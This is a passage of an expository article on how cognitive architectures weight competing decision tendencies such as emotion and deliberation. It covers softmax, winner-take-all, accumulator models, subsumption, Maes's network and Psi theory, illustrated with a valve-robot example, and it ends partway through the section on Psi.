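# Dynamic weighting of competing decision tendencies in cognitive architectures

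## Competing tendencies, weights and cognitive architectures

In dynamic weighting, an agent has several internal processes that favour different actions, and the influence of each process on the final choice changes as the agent works. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people and other animals behave under competing pressures, and engineers use it to build robots and software agents. For example, a maintenance robot in a chemical plant may need about forty seconds to close a valve. Ten seconds in, a heat sensor sets off an alarm. The robot's alarm routine now favours leaving the room at once, while its planning routine still favours staying to finish closing the valve, and the robot cannot do both.

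Each of these routines is a *decision tendency*, a process inside an agent that favours some actions over others, even if the agent does not end up taking them. Suppose each tendency scores the action it favours. The *weight* of a tendency is the number by which the robot multiplies that tendency's scores before combining them with the others, most simply by addition. If the planner scores staying at 8, the alarm scores leaving at 2, and both weights are 1, the robot stays and keeps turning the valve. If the alarm's weight rises to 5, its weighted score for leaving becomes 10, which exceeds the planner's 8, so the robot leaves, although neither the sensor reading nor the plan has changed.

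A tendency's *effective influence*, the product of its weight and signal strength, decides the outcome. A hotter room could have caused the same retreat with the weight still at 1, by raising the alarm's signal from 2 to 10. An observer cannot tell from the robot's movements alone whether a higher weight or a stronger signal caused the retreat. Predictions based only on the weights will also be wrong when a heavily weighted tendency has a faint signal.

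If the alarm's weight were 50, its pull would be 100, and the robot would leave even if the planner tripled its score for staying. This is *dominance*, in which one tendency determines the choice almost regardless of what the others favour. *Arbitration* is the process that sets the weights or chooses which system controls behaviour. In the robot, it might be a single line of code that raises the alarm's weight as the temperature rises, or a trained network that estimates how much to trust each routine.

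A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed design for a whole mind or agent, covering its memories, its processes and how they together produce action. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there are around three hundred such designs and examined 84 of them. Soar, ACT-R and CLARION are among the few that appear in most surveys. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also warn against confusing an architecture with the agents built in it. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system that Soar itself lacks, and published descriptions often leave it unclear whether an ability belongs to the architecture or to one program. The same distinction matters for weights. If a demonstration shows fear overriding a plan, the override may be part of the architecture, and so of every agent built on it, or it may be code that a programmer added for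 that demonstration.

### Learning, weighting and switching

A robot can become more or less cautious in quite different ways. If its heat sensor gives false alarms all winter, its learning algorithm may gradually reduce the parameter that links the sensor to the alarm routine. This change takes months and persists. Arbitration may raise the alarm's weight from 1 to 5 as the room heats up and lower it again as the room cools, all within a minute and without changing the learned parameter. The designers may also have installed a cut-out that disconnects the planner from the wheels above 90 degrees and gives the escape routine full control.

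Strictly speaking, dynamic weighting is the change in weights within the minute. The cut-out is its limiting case, since it amounts to setting the planner's weight to zero. A very heavily weighted alarm produces nearly the same behaviour, but the planner's score still enters the sum, so an extraordinary reason to stay could in principle win, which is impossible once the cut-out has acted. Slow learning plays a background role by setting where the alarm's weight starts and how steeply it climbs. Two robots with identical arbitration rules will therefore leave the same hot room at different moments if one of them has had a winter of false alarms.

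### Simon's interrupt

The idea that emotion might play this role in an information-processing system goes back to an objection the psychologist Ulric Neisser raised in 1963. He argued that human thinking begins in close association with emotions and serves many motives at once, and that computer programs had neither property. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, set out to show that such programs could have both.

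Simon assumed that the mind is basically serial, handling only a few things at a time. A program such as "walk to the 1400 block" breaks down into repeatedly walking one block and crossing one intersection, and every step serves the top-level goal. Such a system can serve several goals without anything resembling emotion. It can test each option against many criteria, as chess programs of the time did with piece protection and control of the centre. It can also queue its goals, dealing with thirst after it has finished looking for food.

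Queuing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each arises well before the need behind it becomes critical. The second condition doesn't hold in a fire, so a robot that queues "escape" behind "close the valve" may close the valve but fail to get out.

Simon's remedy was an interrupt system. A process must keep monitoring events while the main task runs, either in parallel or by rapid alternation, and it must be able to set the current program aside, permanently or until the emergency is over. Sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs and alarming associations in memory can all trigger an interrupt. In Simon's simple mechanism for bodily needs, a drive rises with the hours of deprivation, and it rises faster when the body can store less of what it needs. At a certain threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts the current activity. Simon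 connected much of what people call emotional behaviour with this system and largely left feelings aside. In this sense, "emotion" names a function in decision-making, and applying the word to the valve robot does not imply that the robot feels anything.

Simon's theory is mostly one of switches controlled by graded quantities. Hunger, for example, takes over from the current program only when it crosses a threshold. But Simon also predicted that a stronger original drive should make an animal less sensitive to interruption, so that a hungrier rat would learn less about where in a maze it receives shocks. This comes close to weighting competing signals, because the strength of the current goal counts against the strength of the interrupting stimulus.

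He also saw that interruption usually helps, because it replaces one organised activity with another that suits the emergency. But an intense stimulus that persists can interrupt the response it set off. For the robot, an alarm that fires again every second would keep sending the escape routine back to its first step, so the robot would neither close the valve nor reach the door.

### Frijda's control precedence

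The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda gave strength and degree a much larger role. In his book *The Emotions* (1986), he treated emotions as outcomes of a process in which people assess events against their own concerns, and the assessment changes what they are ready to do. He defined an action tendency as a readiness for a kind of action, with each kind identified by the result it aims at. In fear, the aim is safety, which a frightened person may reach by running, hiding or shutting a door.

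That flexibility separates an action tendency from a reflex. A reflex runs as soon as its triggering conditions hold, but Frijda argues that readiness exists only where inhibition can still block the action. By this standard, the robot's 90-degree cut-out is a reflex. The weighted alarm routine is closer to an action tendency because the planner can still outweigh it.

Most tendencies are not emotional. In *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino gives the example of his own tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. Such a tendency lacks *control precedence*, Frijda's term for the way an emotional tendency takes priority over other claims on thought and action. On Scarantino's reading of Frijda, an emotional tendency interrupts other activities, searches for a chance to act, prepares body and mind for the action while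 keeping other goals from taking control, and persists through interruptions once the action has begun. An alarm routine built on this pattern would stop the valve job, look for exits, take processor time away from the planner, and keep heading for the door even when a new instruction arrived.

In the simple picture, the planner and the alarm each complete their evaluations, and the weights then determine which one prevails. Under control precedence, the alarm also takes processor time away from the planner. The planner's score for staying might drop from 8 to 3 because it had no time to check how long the valve would take. An observer looking at the weighted scores would see a weak plan lose, and might miss that the alarm had weakened it.

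Precedence comes in degrees. In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino contrasts fear of a charging tiger, where precedence is at its maximum, with fear of a possibly hostile audience before a talk, where the urge to avoid still intrudes but much less. When Scarantino asked about the term in an interview (*Nico Frijda*, 2014), Frijda said that emotional actions differ in how much priority they get when several actions compete for preparation or execution.

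According to Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, the outcome of that competition depends on the tendencies' relative strength. One tendency may override another, as when an animal's withdrawal from an expected shock defeats its approach to its own young. Two tendencies may also reach a compromise, such as sharing a disputed object. Or they may weaken each other, as when an animal that is both drawn to a place and afraid of it stands still halfway. A robot in the same balance would stop in the doorway, with the valve still open behind it and the heat rising. Such mixtures seem to be common in people. Frijda and colleagues cite a diary study in which 31 per cent of reported emotions involved more than one emotion at once.

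This has well-known difficulties as a theory of what emotions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that grief and depression seem to lower the readiness to act, and that regret concerns a past that no action can change. These objections matter less for designing agents, because an engineer can use the idea of a tendency with variable precedence without believing that it explains grief.

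### Why designers want weights that change

Suppose the planner needs fifteen seconds to work out whether it is safe to finish work on the valve. If designers always rank the alarm first, the robot abandons a leaking valve whenever somebody welds nearby, but if they always rank the planner first, the robot will still be calculating when the ceiling collapses. Neither order suits both situations, and there is no way to know in advance which one will occur.

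*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) gives an evolutionary version of this argument, in which emotions survived because they are quick rules of thumb for creatures with little time and limited computing power, and because simulating many possible futures uses energy and often finishes too late. Borotschnig presents the account as speculative, but the point about time holds without the evolutionary story. Scarantino argues that acting on partial evidence can be rational when gathering the rest would leave no time to act. But acting this way can also be fatal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who panics in a burning house, ignores the fireman's directions and heads for the closest door, which leads into the one part of the house without an exit. The person was right to seek safety, but a few seconds of attention would have produced a better route.

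Fixed weights are probably sufficient for many machines, because the signals themselves change. With both weights fixed at 1, the robot leaves a room that is hot enough and stays in a cooler one. Changing weights are useful when neither signal includes a relevant fact. For example, the temperature reading does not reflect that the sensor failed its last inspection, and the planner's score for staying does not reflect how out of date the plan is. A designer can account for such facts by making the weights depend on them.

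The alternative is to replace the separate tendencies with a single score for each action. This is tidier, but the robot then typically has to estimate the outcomes of its actions before it moves, which brings back the delay that the alarm routine was meant to avoid. Arbitration must also be fast, because time spent deciding whether to deliberate delays the robot too.

Designers have applied the changing quantity at different points in the architecture. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of work on emotion in AI, describes systems in which an emotional variable adjusts attention, the priority of goals or the depth of search while the agent runs. In one of these, a path planner, a robot's emotional state alters its speed or how close it prefers to get to things. Its speeds and completion times differed significantly from those of versions without emotion, which shows that the variable had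 an effect but not that it led to better choices. In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026), an emotional assessment influences which need the agent selects as dominant when motives compete, a role the paper describes as emotion's switching function.

### Three contrasts that do not line up

"Emotional" versus "deliberate", "habitual" versus "planned", and "automatic" versus "explicit" are three different contrasts. Examples like the valve robot's alarm, which is emotional in function and also quick and unreasoned, encourage people to treat them as one. Emotional and deliberate choices differ in what drives them: an urgent assessment of harm or benefit, or working out the consequences before acting. Habitual and planned actions differ in where their values come from: a habit relies on values stored from past reward (*model-free* control), while a plan computes them from a model of the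 world (*model-based* control). Automatic and explicit processes differ in whether they run by themselves or draw on knowledge that the agent can attend to and put into words.

Emotional actions need not be impulsive. In one of Scarantino's examples, someone writes a pointed letter of complaint the day after an insult, acting from anger but deliberating over every sentence. Frijda and colleagues hold that all impulsive actions are emotional but that many emotional actions are deliberate. They also distinguish impulse from habit. In their example, a rioter picks up a bicycle that happens to be standing there and throws it at a police van, which the rioter had not planned and presumably had never practised.

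Simon's example of a cyclist shows that automatic and emotional behaviour are distinct. A beginner who tries to hold a conversation while riding keeps breaking off to watch the road. With practice, balancing needs less and less attention, the interruptions become rarer, and signs of emotion fade too, so in this case behaviour becomes less emotional as it becomes more automatic.

Habit and planning can compete or cooperate. *IMWM* (2026), a paper on planning in AI systems, draws on a neuroscience account in which the more reliable of the two controls the choice. It also cites behavioural evidence from Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) that people can use planning to select a whole practised sequence, which the habit system then carries out. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that Ron Sun, who proposed a set of criteria for cognitive architectures, noted uncertainty about the dichotomy between implicit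 and explicit processes.

Emotion and deliberation may compete less often than they seem to. Frijda and colleagues argue that impulses are often held back by other impulses, as when fear of retaliation restrains anger. They reject the view that self-control generally consists of a shift from an impulsive system to a reflective one. Researchers also dispute whether people have two separate systems at all.

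Reports of evidence should therefore specify which contrast it concerns. An experiment in which people under pressure fall back on well-practised choices would provide evidence about habit and planning. To conclude that fear had outweighed their reasoning, one would also have to show that they were afraid and that the fear worked through habit. Similarly, the robot's alarm routine could be a table of values learned from past fires, a fixed rule, or a small, fast planner with a large weight, and a result about one design would not automatically apply to the others.

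## How weighted tendencies are combined into one action

The valve robot has only one set of wheels, so the preferences of its alarm and its planner must produce a single movement. Four methods recur in the literature. The robot can add up the weighted scores, let the strongest tendency take full control, let the options compete over time until one reaches a threshold, or follow a priority order that the designer set in advance. With the same scores and weights, the robot can leave the room under one method and stay at the valve under another.

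### Weighted sum and softmax

Suppose the alarm and the planner each score two actions, FLEE and STAY. The alarm, as the emotional tendency, gives FLEE 1.0 and STAY 0.2. The planner, as the deliberative one, gives FLEE 0.1 and STAY 0.8. Let the emotional weight be w and the deliberative weight 1 − w, so that raising one lowers the other. The combined scores are then:

FLEE = 1.0w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.9w

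STAY = 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.6w

Subtracting the second from the first gives FLEE's lead, 1.5w − 0.7, which is zero at w = 0.467. The robot prefers to stay below that weight and to leave above it.

*Softmax* turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number called the *temperature*, T, raises e to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, this simplifies to:

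P(FLEE) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/T))

| Emotional weight w | Lead of FLEE | P(FLEE) at T = 0.1 | P(FLEE) at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 62% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | over 99% | 79% |

Raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a robot that usually stays into one that nearly always flees at the low temperature, but barely affects its behaviour at the high temperature. If the fire grows instead and the alarm's scores double to 2.0 and 0.4, the robot flees 90% of the time at w = 0.4 and T = 0.1, slightly more often than if the alarm's weight had risen to 0.6 with the original scores.

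So a weight of 0.9 does not by itself make the alarm dominant, because dominance depends on the temperature as well as on the effective influence of each tendency. With the original scores and T = 0.1, the alarm is dominant, since the robot still flees more than 99% of the time even if the planner gives STAY 1.0 and FLEE 0. At T = 0.5, though, the robot stays at the valve by chance in about one case in five.

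Recent designs still use this rule. In *Simulating Episodic Like Memory in Octopus* (2026), a simulated octopus looks up the expected value of its options in memory and applies softmax to choose one, such as hunting shrimp. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) uses softmax twice. Current needs, remembered episodes and a merged emotional state each favour certain broad modes of behaviour, such as approaching or fleeing. The controller adds up these weighted preferences and converts the totals into probabilities with a first softmax, whose temperature depends on arousal. Each mode then scores the concrete actions. The controller averages these scores, weighted by the mode probabilities, and a second softmax picks the action. A mode that ranks second therefore still has some influence on the action.

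A less obvious weakness of plain addition is that it rewards actions that many systems favor. In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) tested several designs on a simulated animal that had to find food and water, avoid predators, keep clean and mate. One design, based on work by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton, summed the preferences of all the animal's systems. Moving was useful to almost every system, so the MOVE actions always had the highest total, and the animal walked about without ever eating, drinking or mating.

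Tyrrell first penalised actions whose reward was distant or uncertain. This weakened MOVE, but it also made a starving animal ignore food it could plainly see. The version that worked used milder penalties and changed how preferences were added, so that the strongest preference for an action counted most and the others added only a little.

### Winner-take-all

In a winner-take-all system, the strongest competitor suppresses the rest. The system can use the same weighted scores as before, and it selects a single action without randomness, except in a tie.

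If the robot sums the scores for each action before the actions compete, winner-take-all is softmax at a temperature close to zero. The result can differ if the tendencies compete first and only the winner's scores determine the action. At w = 0.45, the alarm's best weighted score is 0.45, for FLEE, and the planner's is 0.44, for STAY, so the alarm wins and the robot leaves. Summing the weighted scores for each action would have kept the robot at the valve, by 0.53 to 0.505, because the planner gives FLEE only 0.055 while the alarm gives STAY 0.09.

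Suppose the robot has a third option, stepping behind a heat shield and continuing to turn the valve from there, which the alarm scores at 0.7 and the planner at 0.6. With equal weights, the shield gets 0.65 in total, FLEE 0.55 and STAY 0.50. But a contest between tendencies will never select the shield, whatever the weights, because neither tendency scores it highest.

Tyrrell gives a similar case, in which an animal has a hazard to its north and food to its west. If hazard avoidance alone determines its action, the animal runs south. If hazard avoidance and feeding both contribute, it goes west, which is safe enough and also leads to food.

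To test the effect of discarding weaker preferences, Tyrrell compared the summing design with a winner-take-all version that kept the same connections and weights but passed on only the strongest preference at each point. Over 6,600 simulated runs each, the summing design reached an average genetic fitness of 8.31 and the winner-take-all version 6.11. The gap depended heavily on the simulated environment. In one version the two designs were almost level, at 3.61 and 3.48, and in another they scored 13.38 and 7.79. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect, because the two designs calculated their top-level inputs differently and Tyrrell had put a lot of work into improving the summing design. Still, it is decent evidence that discarding weaker preferences can substantially reduce fitness.

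Winner-take-all selection is quick, and the agent never partly carries out two actions at once. It also suits designs that store separate sets of values. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes agents in which emotion switches between several sets of learned values, with only one guiding the choice at a time.

### Competing accumulators

Both rules so far compare scores at a single instant. Real signals fluctuate, so a robot that acted on its first reading might flee because of one faulty sample. *The time course of perceptual choice* (Usher and McClelland, 2001) proposed the *leaky competing accumulator*, a model of how people decide what they are seeing.

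Each option has an accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it. At every step, new input raises the total, part of it leaks away, the rival totals reduce it (*mutual inhibition*), and random noise moves it up or down. The total cannot fall below zero. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes two ways to reach a decision. Either the first option whose total reaches a threshold is chosen, or, if the decision has to come at a set time, the option with the higher total at that moment is chosen.

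The FLEE and STAY scores can serve as inputs. *Modeling and Optimization of Human-machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2019) simulates the model in discrete steps, with a leak of 0.1 and an inhibition of 0.2. Without noise, the update for FLEE is:

new FLEE = FLEE − 0.1 × FLEE − 0.2 × STAY + input

At w = 0.5, the combined scores are 0.55 for FLEE and 0.50 for STAY, which are also the totals after one step. After two steps the totals are 0.945 and 0.84. Both keep rising until step 7, when STAY peaks at about 1.37. After that, FLEE pushes STAY down faster than new input can raise it. With a threshold of 3, FLEE wins at step 19, when STAY is down to 0.47. At w = 0.6, FLEE wins at step 9. Unlike in the other rules, the weight here affects how long the robot hesitates as well as what it does.

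The balance between leak and inhibition determines which evidence counts most. If they are equal, the gap between the two totals changes only with noise and the difference between the inputs, which is again 1.5w − 0.7 in the example. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) shows that the model then reduces to the simpler diffusion model, driven by that difference. If inhibition is stronger than leak, as in the example, any gap grows on its own by 10 per cent per step, so early evidence counts more than late evidence.

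This is also how the rule typically fails. Suppose the robot starts at w = 0.4, so that STAY builds up a lead, and the alarm raises w to 0.6 while the robot is still deciding. If the change comes after step 10, FLEE overtakes STAY about 17 steps later and wins. If it comes after step 12, STAY's lead is already growing faster than the new inputs can reduce it. STAY reaches the threshold at step 24, even though the weighted sum has favoured leaving for twelve steps.

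Weights can also be applied after the evidence has been added up. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* uses the model for choices in which one answer may carry a larger reward. Participants had to answer promptly after a cue, and the model compares the two totals at that moment, possibly with an offset. A robot designer could similarly leave the evidence for fleeing unchanged but require less of it before the robot flees.

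Some evidence suggests that people adjust the inhibition itself. *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice's competitive edge* compared choices where people had to pick one option with choices where the options did not exclude each other. Simulations with weaker inhibition matched the difference in behaviour, but those with a lower threshold did not.

However, according to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, researchers often cannot recover the model's parameters reliably from behaviour, so estimates from such fits may be spurious. The inclusivity study is less exposed to this problem because its argument rests more on qualitatively different patterns of choice than on exact estimates. Some settings are indistinguishable even in principle. *Consistent Implementation of Decisions in the Brain* demonstrates that,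 in the linear version of the model, feeding the same extra input to both accumulators changes speed and accuracy in the same way as lowering the threshold. An observer therefore could not tell from behaviour alone whether an alarm had excited all of a robot's options equally or lowered its threshold.

### Fixed priority

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the *subsumption architecture*, which does not use scores. It is a stack of layers that each produce a complete behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the third picks out distant places that look reachable and steers the robot towards them.

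Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A wire from a higher layer can end at a lower module's input, where its message replaces the usual one for a set time (*suppression*), or at the module's output, where it blocks messages for a set time (*inhibition*, in a different sense from the accumulator's). The rule takes messages as inputs, without the weight w, and outputs whichever message gets through. If the planner's wire suppresses the alarm's, the robot stays for as long as the planner keeps sending, but if the alarm's wire suppresses the planner's, any message from the alarm makes the robot leave.

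In Brooks's robot, the more purposeful layers override the more protective ones, whereas Simon's interrupt lets an emergency break into a plan. Brooks's robot is still protected because the planner's headings pass through a module that adjusts them to avoid obstacles, and the signal that halts the robot in front of an object still reaches the module that drives it forward.

The lower layers also keep running while the higher ones interfere with them. If a higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour that still makes sense. Brooks reports that the robot ran for some hours without hitting anything, though he adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

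No fixed order suits every situation, as the leaking valve showed. Brooks points out that a robot inspecting railway tracks should abandon the last ten ties if it hears a train. Fixed wiring can handle this only if someone has built a module that listens for trains and connected it in the right place. A faint alarm and an urgent one also have the same effect once sent. The valve robot's 90-degree cut-out is deliberately blunt in the same way.

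### Where averaging fails

Suppose a pillar stands in a robot's path. One tendency is to swerve 30 degrees to the left, and the other is to swerve 30 degrees to the right. If the robot weights them equally and averages their commands, it steers at zero degrees and drives straight into the pillar. Unequal weights do not help much. With 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, the robot turns 6 degrees to the left, which probably still causes a collision. If the weights shift gradually from one side to the other, the steering passes through every heading that leads to a collision.

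Something similar happened to Brooks's robot, which steers around obstacles using a module that adds forces. Every obstacle pushes the robot away and the goal pulls it forward. When a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall, the two forces nearly cancelled out and the robot sat still. The module was adding the forces correctly, so the fix had to come from another module, which detected after a few seconds that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

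Animals sometimes show the same kind of conflict in their muscles. Tyrrell quotes the ethologist Konrad Lorenz on a goose that wants grain from a person's hand but hardly dares to take it. Its neck trembles violently, which Lorenz thought was probably because one set of muscles stretches it forward while another pulls it back. Tyrrell takes the goose as evidence that animals do not shut down the losing tendency. That seems fair, but the example is weak support for blending, because the trembling helps the goose neither get the grain nor escape.

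The usual solution is to combine scores for whole actions instead of combining the commands themselves. Suppose the left-hand tendency scores left at 1.0, right at 0.3 and straight ahead at 0, and the other tendency swaps the scores for left and right. With equal weights, left and right both get 0.65 and straight ahead gets 0. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax chooses left or right and almost never straight ahead into the pillar. At 0.5 it would still choose straight ahead about one time in eight, so a robot that uses a high softmax temperature also needs a rule that removes unacceptable actions before sampling.

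This works only if each tendency scores every possible action instead of outputting only its top choice. A command to turn 30 degrees left carries no information about how bad it would be to go straight ahead. Averaging commands is harmless when every value between them is acceptable, as with speed. If the alarm's command is two metres per second and the planner's is one, 1.5 metres per second is acceptable.

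### Maes's activation network

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted robots that could react quickly and still plan. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) presents a design in which modules excite and inhibit each other, and the choice of action emerges from these interactions rather than from a central program.

Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, explains the mechanism with a robot that sands boards. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, lists of what it will make true and false, and an activation level. PICK-UP-BOARD, for instance, needs a board within reach and an empty hand, and it results in a board in the hand. At every step the network does the following:

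1. The current situation adds activation to modules whose conditions it meets, goals add activation to modules that would achieve them, and goals already achieved take activation away from modules that would undo them.
2. Modules pass activation along their links. One that can run excites those it would make possible. One that cannot run yet excites those that could prepare the way for it, so SAND-BOARD excites PICK-UP-BOARD while the hand is empty. Every module also inhibits those that would undo its conditions.
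3. A decay function keeps the overall level within bounds.
4. Of the modules that can run and are above a threshold, the one with the highest activation acts, and its level returns to zero.

Five global parameters tune the network's behaviour. One sets how much activation comes from goals and flows backwards from them, and another how much comes from the senses and flows forwards. Their ratio makes the network more goal-driven or more situation-driven. If the valve robot had such a network with a closed valve as its goal, raising the first parameter would strengthen the modules that lead to that goal, and raising the second would strengthen the modules that the hot room makes possible. The other three are the threshold, which trades speed for looking further ahead; the sensitivity to conflicts between goals; and the amount of past activation that carries over. These parameters act like weights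 on sources of activation throughout the network, not on individual tendencies.

Maes found the parameters hard to set by hand, partly because changing one altered the effect of the others. The 1991 paper adds a second network of nine modules that monitors and adjusts the first during operation. One module lowers the threshold when choosing takes longer than the surroundings take to change, and another lowers it when the first network is deadlocked because no module is strong enough to act. When the second network raises one parameter, it lowers the others slightly to keep their sum constant. Starting from random values, it fairly quickly reached settings that it no longer changed. This shows that it can find settings that meet its own criteria, but not that the robot does well with them. Gershenson and González instead used reinforcement learning to adjust, during operation, a parameter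 that governs how internal and external stimuli combine.

Tyrrell tested Maes's network in the same simulated environment as the other designs, and it scored 0.25, against 8.31 for the best. Maes had specified the network more exactly than other theorists had specified theirs, which left Tyrrell less room to interpret it favourably, but the main causes were in the network's design. Activation from hunger reached "walk towards food" only through "eat", and Tyrrell could find no rule for dividing activation that kept the competition fair in all circumstances. The network's sensors were also all-or-nothing, so it could not distinguish barely perceived food from food right in front of it. Tyrrell had spent a long time trying other equations and parameter values. Adjusting the relative weights of goals and situation does little good if the signals have lost relevant information or been badly routed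 before the weights are applied.

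## How needs, emotion and arousal set the weights

In the designs described so far, an engineer chose the weights by hand, or a second network tuned a few parameters while the first one ran. Animals behave differently depending on how hungry, hurt or worked up they are, and several cognitive architectures copy this. Depending on the architecture, the agent's condition may change the strength of a tendency's signal, the temperature of the final choice, or how thoroughly the agent plans. Fewer designs let it change a weight in the strict sense.

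### An emotional controller, step by step

Borotschnig built a controller that uses emotion as a quick rule of thumb, first in 2025 and then as a twenty-step loop in 2026. The agent attaches an emotional label to every episode it stores and reuses the label when something similar happens.

If the valve robot ran on this controller, it would first classify its situation by combining readings from the room and its own body with a measure of how far each of its basic needs falls short. The result would be a category such as "overheating room, job unfinished".

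Next, the controller turns unmet needs into *affect*, an emotional state represented by numbers. One common format uses two numbers, valence (how good or bad things are) and arousal. Another uses a number for each basic emotion, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full intensity). A low battery might register as a kind of hunger, and an overheating casing as a kind of fear.

The controller then searches its memory for similar episodes and retrieves the affect stored with them. If the robot once lost a sensor in a burning pump room, the controller retrieves the affect label from that episode, even if most details have faded. It combines this remembered affect with the affect from current needs into one emotional state.

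The needs, the remembered episodes and the fused affect each hint at a *policy*, or broad mode of behaviour, and the controller adds up the hints:

h = a_n × h_need + a_m × h_mem + a_a × h_aff

Each h is a set of scores, one per policy, and each a is a coefficient that determines how much its source counts. With invented numbers for two policies, WORK and WITHDRAW, the sum might look like this:

| Source of the hint | Coefficient | Cool room: WORK / WITHDRAW | Hot room: WORK / WITHDRAW |
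|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Similar episodes | 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.9 |
| Fused affect | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| Total | | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.72 |

The two rounds of softmax described earlier then lead from these totals to a concrete action, with arousal setting the temperature of the first.

After the robot acts, the controller appraises the new situation, again from two sources. One is how good or bad the situation is in itself, and the other is the gap between what the robot expected and what happened. Borotschnig likens this gap to reward prediction error, which many learning algorithms use to correct their estimates. The controller combines the two appraisals and stores the episode with its new label, so a robot that has fled from a harmless welding job may be slower to flee from the next one.

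### What moves and what stays constant

In the table, the robot's preference switches from WORK to WITHDRAW while every coefficient keeps its value. The coefficients a_n, a_m and a_a are also constants in the published formula. Heat and memory change the hints, and arousal changes the temperature. The controller therefore has fixed weights and changing signals, although to an observer it would look as if an emotion were gaining weight.

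If high arousal lowers the temperature, as it does in many models, it makes the robot more decisive without favouring affect over needs and memory. When the temperature falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the probability of WITHDRAW in the hot room rises from 76% to 97%. Dividing all the scores by a third of the old temperature is the same as tripling the coefficients for needs, memory and affect, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

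Arousal can make the robot less likely to withdraw from an unfamiliar danger. In a chemical leak of a kind the robot has never met, its sensors register that something is wrong and arousal rises, but no remembered episode matches, so the hints stay as they were in the cool room. The lower temperature then cuts the probability of WITHDRAW from 27% to 5%. The robot becomes more likely to keep working because arousal has amplified an existing preference that happens to be mistaken. A designer who wants arousal to make the robot withdraw has to connect it to the hints for withdrawal as well as to the temperature.

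The fused affect already contains information from needs and memory, so the formula counts both twice, once directly and once through h_aff. Setting a_m to zero would therefore not remove the influence of remembered episodes. The memory of the pump-room fire, for example, would still influence the decision through the emotional state it helped to produce.

### Where deliberation comes in

All three hints in the formula belong to the emotional side. In the 2025 version, the controller first derives a few candidate actions from the emotional state. It calls the planner only if time permits and the stakes are high. Otherwise, the list of planned proposals stays empty. The robot therefore acts on emotion alone in a fire, where the stakes are high but there is no time, and also when it has time but little is at risk.

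This is a gate, with no number to express a mild preference for the plan. The pseudocode also doesn't specify how the agent knows that time permits or that the stakes are high. Both judgements have to be quick, like all arbitration. For the valve robot, a crude rule would probably be enough, such as counting any room above 60 degrees as an emergency.

Even when the gate is open, the planner's input includes the emotional candidates, the current emotion, and slower variables for mood and personality. Borotschnig describes the higher layer as refining a first set of responses that emotion produces. The design allows for a planner that only refines this set or one that also adds its own proposals. If stepping behind the heat shield is missing from the set, the first kind of planner would not find it, however much time it had, but the second might.

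The 2025 paper also speculates that intense emotion makes people act more automatically and makes deliberation less likely to override the impulse. The pseudocode doesn't include this effect. Only time and stakes open the gate, so a robot at maximum fear would still call its planner if both conditions were met. A designer could add the effect by making the gate harder to open as arousal rises.

The 2026 version suggests something closer to weighting, in which the agent would fuse emotional and deliberative scores for each action. This would be the weighted sum from the valve example, with a weight w on the emotional scores and 1 − w on the planner's. The paper does not implement this and does not specify what should set w, which is the main question for dynamic weighting. A constant w would give the planner the same weight in a burning room as in a cool one, while a w that rises with arousal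 would reproduce the pattern that the paper attributes to people.

There is little evidence for the controller so far. Borotschnig calls the pseudocode a thought experiment, and the revised version includes example code and a worked toy case. Its main purpose is to find out whether an emotion-like controller can work without the features that several theories associate with consciousness. Neither version compares the controller with one without emotional labels, so nobody knows yet whether the labels lead to better choices.

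### Needs that compete for control: Psi

An older family of architectures starts from competing needs. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed *Psi theory*, a theory of how thinking, motivation and emotion work together, and programmed it as an agent. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe this agent as a steam engine on wheels. It lives on a simulated island with 45 places. Some have water or oily plants for fuel, and some have falling rocks.

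Psi has a tank for each need. When the level drops below its target, a *motivator* becomes active and competes for control of behaviour. Its activity is the logarithm of the sum of its shortfall signals over time. In base ten, sums of 10, 100 and 1,000 give activities of 1, 2 and 3. A neglected need therefore becomes more pressing quickly at first and then more slowly, which keeps any single motivator from becoming disproportionately strong.

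Only one motivator can lead at a time. To choose it, Psi uses this rule:

motive strength = strength of the need × expected success

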